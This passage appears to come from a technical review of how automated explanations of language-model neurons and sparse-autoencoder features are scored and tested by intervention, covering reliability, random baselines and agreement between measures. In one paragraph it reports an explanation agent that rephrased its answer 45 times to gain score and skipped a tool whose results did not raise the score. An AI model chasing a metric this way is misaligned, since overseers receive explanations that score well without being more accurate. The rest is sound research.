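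The scores often differ for the same explanation. Across 800 explanations, simulation had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing but only 0.44 with detection. One explanation described verbs that connect a subject to further details, "often in a formal or descriptive tone", and scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The feature fires on "is" in phrases such as "This is needed because". When fuzzing marks "is", a scorer can match the word to the explanation. Detection doesn't mark words, and almost any sentence contains a verb of this kind, so the explanation doesn't help to pick out the sentences that activate the feature.

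Another explanation, for web addresses with query parameters, got 0.97 for fuzzing and 0.19 for simulation. The scorer easily distinguished a marked web address from other marked text, but it could not predict which parts of the address activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score. A large gap between two scores can also show what kind of mistake an explanation contains.

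### Errors that random texts miss

Some errors escape because the texts that would reveal them are rare. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the label "2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong. The five top texts all contain "2000", so the simulator predicts them correctly. The mistake can only show up if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If a fraction p of all texts do, the probability of this is

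1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If 0.1% of texts contain "2001", the test has about a 0.5% chance of exposing the error. Otherwise, the wrong label can get a perfect score.

Even a sample of 100 random non-activating texts, as in the tests by Paulo and colleagues, has only about a 10% chance of including "2001". If it did, one wrong answer among 200 texts would lower the detection score by only half a percentage point.

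Huang and colleagues therefore tested for each kind of error. They sampled 300 explanations at random from those in OpenAI's collection that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the explanation covered and put each into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron did fire and had GPT-3.5 classify whether the explanation covered them. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and removed wrong or ambiguous ones.

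Average precision was 0.64, so neurons did not activate in over a third of the cases that their explanations covered. Average recall was 0.50, so half of the activations occurred in cases that the explanations did not cover. The average F1 score, which combines the two and is high only if both are high, was 0.56. Random pairings of neurons and explanations had an F1 score of zero, so the explanations contained some information about the neurons. But 0.56 is poor for explanations that scored among the best on OpenAI's own measure.

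Many of the errors resemble the invented example. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. One labelled "color-related words" responded to "violet" and "pink" but not to "magenta". Someone who saw only the top examples would have no reason to doubt either label.

The correlation between F1 and the original simulation score was −0.1, so among these neurons a higher score was no sign of a more accurate explanation. This doesn't mean that the simulation score is useless. All 300 explanations had scores between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to be weak within such a narrow range. F1 also counts any activation above zero, while the simulation score gives more weight to strong ones. The result does mean that someone who keeps only explanations scoring above 0.8 cannot use the remaining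 differences in score to find the reliable ones. (Huang and colleagues also tested what the neurons do to the output, with worse results.)

### Measures that fail to react to a wrong label

The formula can also hide errors, as the two sanity checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* show. In the missing labels test, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng randomly remove half of a concept's correct labels to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they add false labels until the concept has twice as many labels, to imitate an explanation that is too broad. A measure passes if its score drops by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, both on real neurons from image and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

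| Result | Measures |
|---|---|
| Pass both tests | Correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU, AUPRC |
| Fail when the label is too narrow | Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC, difference in mean activation |
| Fail when the label is too broad | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation on top-and-random inputs |
| Fail both tests | Accuracy, rank correlation |
| Inconclusive | WPMI (an information-based measure), inverse AUPRC |

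IoU is the number of inputs that both activate the neuron and have the label, divided by the number that do either. AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. The "inverse" measures swap the roles of neuron and label.

The main reason for failure is that most concepts are rare. Suppose a feature fires on 50 of 50,000 texts, and its label covers those 50 and 50 others. Balanced accuracy averages the share of activating texts that the label covers (100%) and the share of silent texts that it leaves out (99.9%). The result is 99.95%, even though the feature doesn't fire on half of the texts the label covers. Correlation is 0.71, compared with 1 for a perfect label.

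This affects both standard approaches. Simulation scoring uses correlation, which passes the extra labels test on a uniform sample but fails it on top-and-random inputs. Detection usually uses equal numbers of activating and non-activating texts, so its accuracy estimates balanced accuracy. Some researchers report AUC instead, but it also fails the extra labels test.

*Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) still uses a test of this kind. It introduces a language model in which only a few neurons fire at a time. For each of 100 neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description and used it to classify ten texts that activated the neuron and ten that didn't. Accuracy was 87%, compared with 57% for an ordinary model. A gap this large is good evidence that the new model's neurons are easier to describe, but much weaker evidence about any single description, because a description could be far too broad and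 still allow all 20 texts to be classified correctly.

Paulo and colleagues suggest making the test harder by choosing silent texts that activate a similar feature but not the one being tested. If a Dalmatian feature is labelled "dogs", texts about poodles would show that the label is too broad, while random texts about tax law would not. They cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of explanations could not distinguish a feature from its closest neighbours.

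Another option is to write new texts from the explanation and see whether they activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* does this both to train its explainer and to test it. One feature of Gemma 2 9B had the label "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", but a text about an HTML template that fitted this label did not activate the feature. The trained explainer described the feature as references to the programming language Dart, and a text that fitted this description activated it strongly. This method would also show that the "2000 and 2001" label is wrong, because a model would deliberately write texts containing "2001".

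A test with generated texts has the opposite weakness. If the Dalmatian feature were labelled only "Dalmatian puppies", the generated texts would activate it every time, and the test would not reveal that the label omits adult dogs. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng find that evaluations with generated inputs favour explanations that are too specific. Combining such a test with a search through ordinary text for unexplained activations would let each method catch errors that the other misses, which is roughly what Huang and colleagues did.

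### Components with known functions

Researchers can check a score more directly on components whose true function they already know, which none of these tests do. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng used cases such as the final layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for a known class. They paired every neuron with its correct concept and with many wrong ones, then checked how well each measure ranked the correct pairs above the wrong ones. A perfect result is 1, and guessing gives nearly 0. Ordinary correlation did best, averaging 0.88. On top-and-random inputs, its average fell to 0.66, slightly below recall.

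Researchers can also test a method of writing explanations on components whose function is known. Atkinson and Feucht describe such a test of SASC, a system that summarises the phrases that most activate a component. Its developers built artificial components that respond to a known topic, such as mathematics or sarcasm. SASC recovered the right topic in 88% of cases, and in about 67% when the developers added noise or restricted the texts it could use. Atkinson and Feucht note that the texts came from the same dataset as the topics, which may have made the task easier. FIND, a benchmark MIT researchers released in 2023, extends the approach to a large set of programmed functions, so researchers can compare an explanation with the code it is supposed to describe. A good method must succeed on such functions, but artificial components are tidier than the features of a real model.

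### Scores that change from run to run

Even a well-chosen measure is of little use for judging a single feature if its value changes whenever someone repeats the test. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They used SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 features per experiment. Their measure of reliability, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

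reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

Values of at least 0.75 count as good, and values below 0.5 count as poor. An estimate can be slightly negative when there is no sign of a stable difference. In the table, the first number is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
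| Random choice of activating texts | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection was the most stable overall. Rewording the explanations hardly affected simulation scores, but a new random choice of texts reshuffled them completely. Fuzzing was unreliable throughout, even when only the wording of the explanation changed. This is in tension with Paulo and colleagues' finding that fuzzing agrees best with human ratings, though that result covered 81 explanations in a single setup.

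Average detection scores can stay stable while the ranking of features changes. On Pythia-160M, the average stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, but the ten highest-scoring features on one random sample of texts overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as two random lists would. Changes to the pipeline also accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did, so a small gap between the scores of two SAEs in different papers may not reflect any difference between the SAEs.

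Some of the variation is legitimate, because a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia, where it may never fire. But van der Ben and colleagues found similar instability between two general collections of web text, where this explanation does not apply. Their small samples may be part of the reason. Each collection had 10,000 excerpts of 32 tokens, or about 320,000 tokens, while Paulo and colleagues used 10 million. A rare feature might fire only a few times in the smaller sample, so its score would depend heavily on which examples came up. Van der Ben and colleagues also used only one scorer and one layer per model. They are still right to advise repeating the test on new texts before acting on the score of a particular feature.

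### High scores from random networks

Researchers often treat a high average score as evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers to create versions that had learned nothing, then trained SAEs on the activations of both the trained and random versions. Llama 3.1 70B explained and scored 100 features from each SAE.

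In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, which fits Anthropic's earlier finding that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. In another control, the researchers kept the trained weights but replaced each input token with fresh random noise, and scores fell almost to chance.

The noise control helps to explain the result. In a random network, the word "bank" still starts from the same list of numbers every time it appears, and the random layers transform it fairly consistently. An SAE can therefore find a direction that responds to "bank", and an explainer can describe it correctly, because the structure comes from the text. When every occurrence of "bank" starts from different noise, the SAE has no consistent pattern to find. Heap and colleagues raise this explanation as a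 possibility, and their experiments with small artificial networks suggest that random layers can preserve sparse structure in their input and perhaps even strengthen it.

The high scores are accurate because the feature really does fire on "bank", but they don't show that the feature reflects something the model learned to compute. Heap and colleagues were able to separate the trained models from the random ones by calculating how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, which suggests more abstract features, while features in the random models tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. An average explanation score doesn't capture this difference because an explanation like "the word 'bank'" is at least as easy to score as "financial distress".

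Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the language model. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which contains each feature's direction. In one version, they set these directions randomly at the start and let training move them only slightly. The average detection score for one type of SAE was 0.88, compared with 0.90 with normal training.

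That result is less damaging than it looks, because the encoder was free to learn. Detection tests when a feature fires, and a well-trained encoder can fire at sensible times whatever the decoder's direction is. The decoder directions could also change somewhat, since they only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point. That allows a perpendicular component of up to 0.6. A harder test for a detection score is the version with a random, fixed encoder, in which training could adjust only the threshold for firing. About 30% of those features scored above 0.7. It is striking that any did, but this is far from matching a trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general, and recommend reporting random versions like these as a baseline for any new SAE.

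### Experts, an agent and the standard pipeline

If a score measures the quality of explanations, experts who investigate a feature carefully should get high scores. In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne reported a small experiment in which they did not. They began with Delphi, the open-source library that Paulo and colleagues released, and examined its explanations for the first 50 features of an SAE in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. They judged whether each explanation

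- accounted for most of the feature's activations,
- was short,
- survived attempts to find counterexamples,
- had clear boundaries, and
- stated any clear effect on the output.

Nineteen of the 50 explanations, or 38%, failed at least one criterion. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Seven described input patterns for features that seemed to be mainly about the model's next word. Three were unclear or too long, including an 89-word list of days and times that the researchers shortened to "temporal information in formal event announcements". Two were wrong, including one that gave "short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u".

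The researchers then built an agent to avoid these failures. It could look at weak as well as strong activations, write texts to test its hypotheses, amplify a feature to observe the output, and revise its explanation. Human interpretability experts also wrote explanations using Neuronpedia, a website where they could inspect features and run similar tests. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote the automated explanations and scored all three sets on 27 features.

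| Source of the explanation | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features on which it did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

Parkhamchuk and Payne think that the scorer penalises careful explanations. For one feature, Delphi wrote "The phrase 'so far'" and got 97.5% for detection. The expert got 59% for writing that the feature fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" or "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". Any text that contains "so far" fits both explanations, so the expert's version should have identified at least as many of the activating texts. Haiku most likely applied the longer rule badly, perhaps by accepting any text containing "so" or "to".

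The other possibility is that the experts' explanations do predict activations less well. One expert described a feature as responding to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, and this explanation scored 30.5% and 26.5%, well below chance. A scorer that was merely confused would be right about half the time, so scores this low mean that the scorer found the described pattern mainly in texts where the feature is inactive. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that the explanation was accurate when they tested it by hand, but people who test their own hypothesis may choose examples that fit it.

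A third case fits neither reading. An expert wrote that one feature predicts a next word related to applications. This explanation scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. The expert's claim was about the feature's effect, but detection only tests claims about when a feature activates, so the low score is almost no evidence about whether the expert was right.

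The embedding scores provide some support for the first reading. The experts did almost as well as the others on this measure, which doesn't require a model to apply the explanation as a rule. But embeddings mostly capture the general topic, so they would also miss real errors of detail. Earlier results also support the first reading. In OpenAI's study, people wrote better explanations than GPT-4, and Paulo and colleagues found that human explanations scored about as well as those from Llama and Claude. The experts in the new study were trying to satisfy the five criteria, not to help a model classify texts, which may account for much of the difference. Scoring the same explanations with a stronger model, or asking people to do the detection task, would help settle the question, because a sharp rise in the experts' scores would mean that the scorer was the problem.

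The experts did best on only one of the 27 features. If the three sources were equally good, the experts would be expected to do best on about nine, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with this small sample. The sample is more of a problem for generalizing the result, because all the features came from one layer of one small model. It also gives no reason to prefer Delphi to the agent, since they differed by 2.2 percentage points and each did best on 13 features.

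Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that the scores have a ceiling because many SAE features have no clean description. Their own results cast some doubt on this, since a simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one beat both Delphi and the agent. The scores could therefore still be raised, though the explanations may not have improved with them. The agent also tried to raise its score through rewording. On one feature, it tested four hypotheses and then made 45 attempts to rephrase its answer, gaining about two percentage points. It rarely used its tool for observing effects on the output, because the results did not raise its score.

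## Interventions that test what a component does

Researchers test what a component contributes to a model's output by changing its activation while the model runs and comparing the output with that of an unmodified run. They can remove the activation, replace it with a value from another input, or amplify it.

### Three interventions on one neuron

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the model uses the hypothetical "years" neuron to complete "The year after 1848 is". The neuron's activations on 1848, 1972 and 2004 were 3.1, 4.4 and 4.7.

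*Ablation* removes the neuron's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to an average value and letting the later layers run as usual. Zero is the neuron's value on text without years, so it removes the neuron's signal that a year is present. The average over the three years, about 4.1, still indicates a year but not which one. If the answer changes from 1849, it depended on something the neuron supplied, though not necessarily the year. If the answer stays the same, either the neuron didn't contribute to it or another component can do the same job.

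*Interchange* replaces the component's activation with its activation on a second input, as in the earlier swap of the 2004 value into the 1848 prompt. This test is stricter than ablation because passing it requires one particular wrong answer, here 2005, which general damage to the model is unlikely to produce.

In *steering*, the researcher fixes the activation at a high value, perhaps several times its natural maximum, then gives the model an open prompt such as "I think" and reads the continuation. A neuron that promotes dates should fill the text with dates, while the invented neuron would fill it with commas. Steering can reveal effects that are too weak to notice at ordinary strengths, but the component may never be that active in normal use.

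If an intervention changes nothing, the intervention itself may have failed. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), researchers steered a model's internal state towards a different answer. As a check, they did this just before the model gave its answer, and none of the 400 answers changed. The intervention had some effect elsewhere in the text, where it changed the next token in 20 of 400 cases. But the researchers had decided in advance that a failed check would make the experiment uninterpretable, so they drew no conclusion about what the model uses.

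### Swapping the activations of labelled neurons

Huang and colleagues used interchange to test the effect claim in OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL. They start with a set of prompts that differ in one word or phrase, such as the year in "The year after 1848 is". Let b be the prompt the model is processing (the base), s another prompt from the set (the source), and z the activation of neuron a on s. The neuron carries the concept if, for every pair of prompts,

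τ(M[a ← z](b)) = τ(M(s))

The left side is the model's answer to the base prompt when z replaces the neuron's activation, and the right side is its answer to the source prompt. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of pairs for which the two sides match. If 64 of 256 swaps produce the source's answer, the accuracy is 25%. The measure ignores partial effects, so a swap that makes "2005" much more likely but leaves "1849" the most likely answer counts as a failure.

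The researchers chose six concepts that together cover about 80,000 of the explanations, or 27%, and wrote two tasks for each.

| Concept | Share of explanations | Example of a task | Correct continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 13% | "The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles (" | 3.2 |
| Verbs | 9% | "They play piano every day, so I believe last night they also" | played |
| Locations | 4% | "The capital of Canada is" | Ottawa |
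| Names of people | 1% | "Alice didn't come because" | she |
| Time expressions | 0.3% | Give the day after a stated Wednesday | Thursday |
| Plural endings | 0.1% | "The cats ran away because" | they |

They kept only prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, at least 30 per task, and formed 256 pairs from them. Because a concept might be spread over many neurons, they swapped groups ranging from 1% of a layer to all of it. They chose each group in three ways:

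- by explanation, taking the neurons with the highest-scoring explanations that match the concept,
- at random, and
- by correlation, taking the neurons that were most active on the relevant words in the test prompts and least active on other words.

On most of the tasks, choosing which neurons to edit by their explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random. The exception was numbers, where choosing by explanation worked better than random choice but far worse than choosing by correlation.

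This test provides little evidence about the labels for the rarest concepts. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons per layer, and the 0.3% whose labels mention time amount to about 19 neurons. Even the smallest group contained 64 neurons, so most of them must have had labels that did not mention time. This problem doesn't affect verbs or locations, which appear in enough labels to fill the smaller groups.

Like the labels, the correlation method was based only on activations, but it found neurons that mattered to the output. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by correlation accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. So the labels may have failed mainly because they described the activations badly, as the low precision and recall in the same study suggest. The comparison somewhat favours correlation, because that method used the test prompts themselves, while GPT-4 wrote the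 labels from other text.

The experiment also casts doubt on whether single neurons are the right units to explain. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping one neuron changed the model's behaviour in the predicted way. Swapping 20% of the first layer did work, but that is about 1,280 neurons. In middle and later layers, they had to swap neurons across several consecutive layers to see an effect. If a thousand neurons jointly represent the concept of a number, even a well-written label for one of them will fail this test.

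A single component can pass this kind of test when it is larger than a neuron. In GPT-2 small, an attention head, which moves information between tokens, produces 64 numbers per token, while a neuron produces one. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied prompts of the form "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", which the model correctly completes with "Mary". Copying one head's output from a run with one pair of names into a run with another pair restored 102% of the original preference for the correct name.

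### Scoring an explanation by intervention

OpenAI's ablation scoring replaces a neuron's activations in GPT-2 XL with ones simulated from an explanation, then compares the resulting change in the output with the change caused by fixing the neuron at its average activation. The explanation scores 1 if the simulated activations leave the output unchanged, and 0 if they change it as much as the average does.

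Ablation scoring still tests whether the label predicts the neuron's activations, but it gives more weight to errors that affect the output more. It doesn't test whether the label describes the neuron's effect. For example, the invented neuron's label "years" would get a perfect score if the simulator predicted every activation correctly.

Paulo and colleagues proposed an intervention score that does test a description of the effect. The subject model continues a set of prompts, once normally and once with the feature amplified. A scorer model then reads each continuation, and the researchers calculate how probable the explanation is, given that text. The score is

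S = average of [log p(explanation | text with intervention) − log p(explanation | text without it)]

Suppose the explanation is "words about reputation". If its log probability is −20 after the amplified text and −26 after the normal text, the score is the difference, 6. If the amplified text is no more related to reputation than the normal text, the score is about 0.

A strong enough intervention can make any feature look easy to explain, because the model then produces the same few words whatever the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features at a fixed intervention strength. They measure strength as the KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the intervention, which is 0 if the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more.

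At the same intervention strength, features from a trained SAE scored higher than features from a random SAE, and the right explanations scored higher than randomly assigned ones. Some features that were hard to describe from their inputs had clear effects. For example, the feature that makes Gemma 2 9B write about reputation had a detection score of only 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5.

Across features, fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation. The researchers wrote two explanations of each feature, using fuzzing to score the one about its inputs and intervention to score the one about its effects. The correlation therefore means that features with easily described inputs are, if anything, slightly less likely to have easily described effects, not that accurate labels are wrong about effects. A pipeline that keeps only features with high fuzzing scores will discard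 some whose effects are clear.

### Descriptions based on the output

If input-based labels miss effects, one solution is to write labels from the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of doing this.

The first, VocabProj, uses the matrix that turns a model's final internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying a feature's direction v by this matrix W gives

w = W · LayerNorm(v)

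where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step. The largest entries of w are the tokens that the feature promotes most directly, and the smallest are those it suppresses. An explainer model receives the top and bottom 50 tokens and summarises them. This takes one matrix multiplication per feature and no search through text. But it isn't an intervention, and it misses effects that pass through later layers.

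The second method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 short excerpts with the feature fixed at a high value and records which tokens' scores change most. It also captures indirect effects. The researchers compared both methods with the standard approach of describing the texts that activate a feature most strongly.

Each feature description went through two tests. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. This standard is lenient because one strongly activating sentence can be enough to pass. For the output test, the subject model wrote one set of texts with the feature amplified and two more sets with random other features amplified. GPT-4o mini then had to pick the set that matched the description, so guessing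 would succeed a third of the time.

For SAE features from the running state of Gemma 2 2B, standard descriptions passed the input test about 57% of the time and the output test 49% of the time. VocabProj raised the output pass rate to 57% and TokenChange raised it to 55%. If the judge recognised some descriptions and guessed at the others, it recognised only about 24% at a pass rate of 49%, and about 35% at 57%. Descriptions that combined activating texts with output information did best, passing each test about two-thirds of the time.

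The gap was wider for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Standard descriptions passed the input test 86% of the time, but the best methods reached only 45% to 50% on the output test, both for these neurons and for SAE features from the same type of layer. Part of the gap may come from the intervention. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that components in these layers are harder to steer because each layer changes the running state only gradually.

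The researchers also compared standard and VocabProj descriptions of 100 features by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests.

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| They are similar | 41% |
| They cover different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The output description is a broader version of the input description | 23% |
| They have no clear relation | 13% |

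In one unrelated case, the input description was about notable places and organisations, and the output description was about self-reflection and purpose. This sample contained only the more successful descriptions, so the share of similar pairs may be lower among features in general.

Output descriptions can also help with features that never fire in a text collection. Using tokens and sentences suggested by the output, Gur-Arieh and colleagues activated 62% of such features in the running state, but only 9% of those in the other type of layer. Most of the successful inputs were a start marker followed by a single token. They show that a feature can fire, but not that it fires on ordinary text.

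Both methods describe a feature through the tokens it promotes or suppresses. They therefore do poorly on features that no set of words expresses well, such as one that tracks position in a text, and a better explainer would not fix this.

### Separate scores for inputs and effects

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives each description four scores, so that a bad result on one is visible even when another is good.

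- *Clarity* is high if texts that a model writes from the description activate the component more than ordinary texts do.
- *Responsiveness* is high if, among natural texts, those that contain the described concept activate the component more than those that don't.
- *Purity* is high if the component's strongest activations occur only on texts with the concept.
- *Faithfulness* is high if changing the activation makes the model write more about the concept.

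The scores can distinguish different faults in a description. For example, one feature fires on the phrase "under someone's belt", but its description was only "belt". Natural texts that activated the feature contained the word, so responsiveness and purity were high. Clarity was low because a model asked to write about belts rarely used the idiom.

To calculate faithfulness, the researchers have the subject model continue random texts with the component's activation at several strengths, including negative ones. A second model judges whether each continuation contains the concept. If R₀ is the share that do when the activation is zero, and R is the highest share at any strength, then

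faithfulness = max(R − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀)

For example, if the concept appears in 10% of continuations when the activation is zero and in 25% at the best strength, faithfulness is (0.25 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or about 0.17.

Puri and colleagues scored descriptions of 1,000 neurons and 1,000 SAE features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. They used four scores, each ranging from 0 to 1.

| Component | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
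|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |

On average, the descriptions fit the inputs fairly well, but amplifying an SAE feature added little of the described concept to the output, and amplifying a neuron added almost none. These averages do not show what share of the descriptions fit the inputs but not the effect of amplification. The low faithfulness scores are striking because picking the best of several amplification strengths tends to raise the score by chance.

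The difference between neurons and SAE features is less certain. The researchers set an SAE feature's activation to multiples of the highest value they had observed, but they multiplied a neuron's existing activation on the text. If that activation was close to zero, multiplying it would change little, so some neurons may have scored near 0 because the intervention was weak. The measure also cannot detect a component that suppresses a concept, since it only counts increases.

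Improving the standard pipeline did not improve faithfulness. Adding 20 worked examples to an explainer prompt that had none raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61 and responsiveness from 0.76 to 0.81, but faithfulness went from 0.17 to 0.16. Showing the explainer more activating texts, or replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o, also left faithfulness at about 0.17. In a separate comparison, descriptions based on the output matrix had higher faithfulness than the standard method (0.29 against 0.21) but lower clarity (0.38 against 0.57). The explainer needs information about the output to describe a component's effect, and better prompts or models cannot fully replace that information.

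### How closely the measures agree

Other studies have applied several measures to the same components. Most compare a component's causal effects with how selectively it fires or how much weight a statistical method gives it, and few involve written explanations.

Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the name-completion task and found features that fired strongly when a particular name was the correct answer. Removing one of these features weakened the model's preference for that name by about 0.7 logits on average, compared with a normal preference of 3.7, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Logits are the scores a model assigns to tokens before turning them into probabilities. The features had the effect their labels suggested, but the model also had other ways to reach the answer, since it was still correct on 98% of prompts when 15 of the features were removed at once.

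For ten features, Munigety also calculated how much more strongly each one fired when its name was the right answer than when it was the wrong one. The correlation between this selectivity ratio and the effect of removing the feature was −0.56. This is weak evidence that selective features matter less, because a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance with ten features, and the two extreme features, "Sid" and "Eve", account for most of it. The measured effects also vary with the test prompts. Removing the "Sid" feature had an effect of 0.34 in this comparison and 0.85 in another part of the study.

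Rewording the prompts gave a more convincing result. With sentences like "it was Tom who handed a book to", all ten features still fired almost as strongly as before, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42, and for "Sid" it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. A detection score would hardly have changed, so repeating an activation test on new text does not show that a feature's effect is equally stable.

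Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that reads from Gemma 2 9B's activations whether a statement is true. The model had been told to answer falsely. The researchers ranked 16,384 SAE features by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. The rankings had a correlation of 0.10 and shared 12 of their top 100 features, where chance would give fewer than one.

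They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Closest match to the probe, also taking activation strength into account | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Closest match to the probe's direction alone | 6.1% |
| Highest sensitivity alone | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The bottom three rows show why a probe's direction is a poor guide by itself. A feature can point in the same direction as the probe but almost never fire, in which case removing it does nothing. The top row is more encouraging. Once the researchers took activation strength into account, the probe identified influential features better than any other method they tried. This fits the success of the correlation method in the study by Huang and colleagues, where information about when components fire also helped to locate the influential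 ones.

Finding that features influence a model's answers does not show what those features do. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the features that were high in both rankings, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The model became no more honest, and its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The "truth" features affected the answers but did not control honesty, despite their name.

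Within one model, a probe can also recover information from components that don't affect the output and recover little from components that do. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both cases in image models that count objects. A probe could read the count from certain parts of the last layer, but swapping their activations did not affect the answer. In middle layers, swapping the corresponding parts changed the answer even though a probe recovered little about the count. An intervention alone would have shown that these middle-layer parts were important, but not what information they carried.

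Several non-causal methods can agree with each other and still predict causal effects poorly. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested three standard ways of estimating how much each SAE feature contributes to a judgement that a film review is positive. For one type of classifier, the methods' rankings of 116 features correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. The researchers then steered each feature in GPT-2 small and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The methods' correlation with the size of this change was at most 0.28, and they predicted its direction no better than chance.

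Only one of these comparisons includes human judgement. Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, scored ten neurons in the image-and-text model CLIP on four measures:

- selectivity, or how well the neuron's activation separates images of its concept from others,
- causal impact, or how much the model's representation of an image changes when the neuron's activation is set to zero or doubled,
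- robustness, or how stable the activation is when noise and other distortions leave the image recognisable, and
- human consistency, or how often people recognise the concept in images that strongly activate the neuron, including synthetic ones.

Bocini chose the ten neurons for their selectivity, and all scored at least 0.999 on it. The other scores varied widely. The mushroom neuron had a human consistency of 0.78 and the lowest causal impact, 0.08. The fashion-model neuron had the highest causal impact, 0.31, but a human consistency of only 0.44. Across the ten neurons, the rank correlation between human consistency and causal impact is −0.14, indistinguishable from zero in such a small sample. Bocini also reports a strong trade-off between causal impact and robustness, with a correlation of −0.76, but the scores in the thesis's own table give a correlation of about 0.02, so that finding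 is unreliable.

| Study | Measures compared | Correlation | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Fuzzing score and intervention score | Slightly negative | SAE features, Gemma 2 9B |
| Munigety | Selectivity and effect of ablation | −0.56 | 10 SAE features, GPT-2 small |
| Tiwari and colleagues | Match with a probe and sensitivity of the output | 0.10 | 16,384 SAE features, Gemma 2 9B |
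| Xie and Al-Moubayed | Estimated contribution and size of steering effect | 0.28 at most | 116 SAE features, GPT-2 small |
| Bocini | Human consistency and causal impact | −0.14 | 10 neurons, CLIP |

None of these correlations is strongly positive, so a high value on a non-causal measure gives little reason to expect a large or easily described effect. The correlations also do not directly measure how well human ratings of written explanations predict causal faithfulness. Bocini's participants identified what was in images and did not judge descriptions of neurons. Human ratings agree fairly well with fuzzing scores, but that agreement does not show how the ratings relate to intervention scores. To measure that relationship, researchers would need to have people rate descriptions of a set of features and then test the same descriptions by intervening on those features.

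## How an intervention test can mislead

An intervention test checks whether an explanation is faithful by changing a component's activation and measuring the effect on the output. But this alters the model, which may then compute its answer by a route that the original never uses. The test can therefore succeed even when the component normally does nothing, or fail even when the component matters.

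### Patching along a direction

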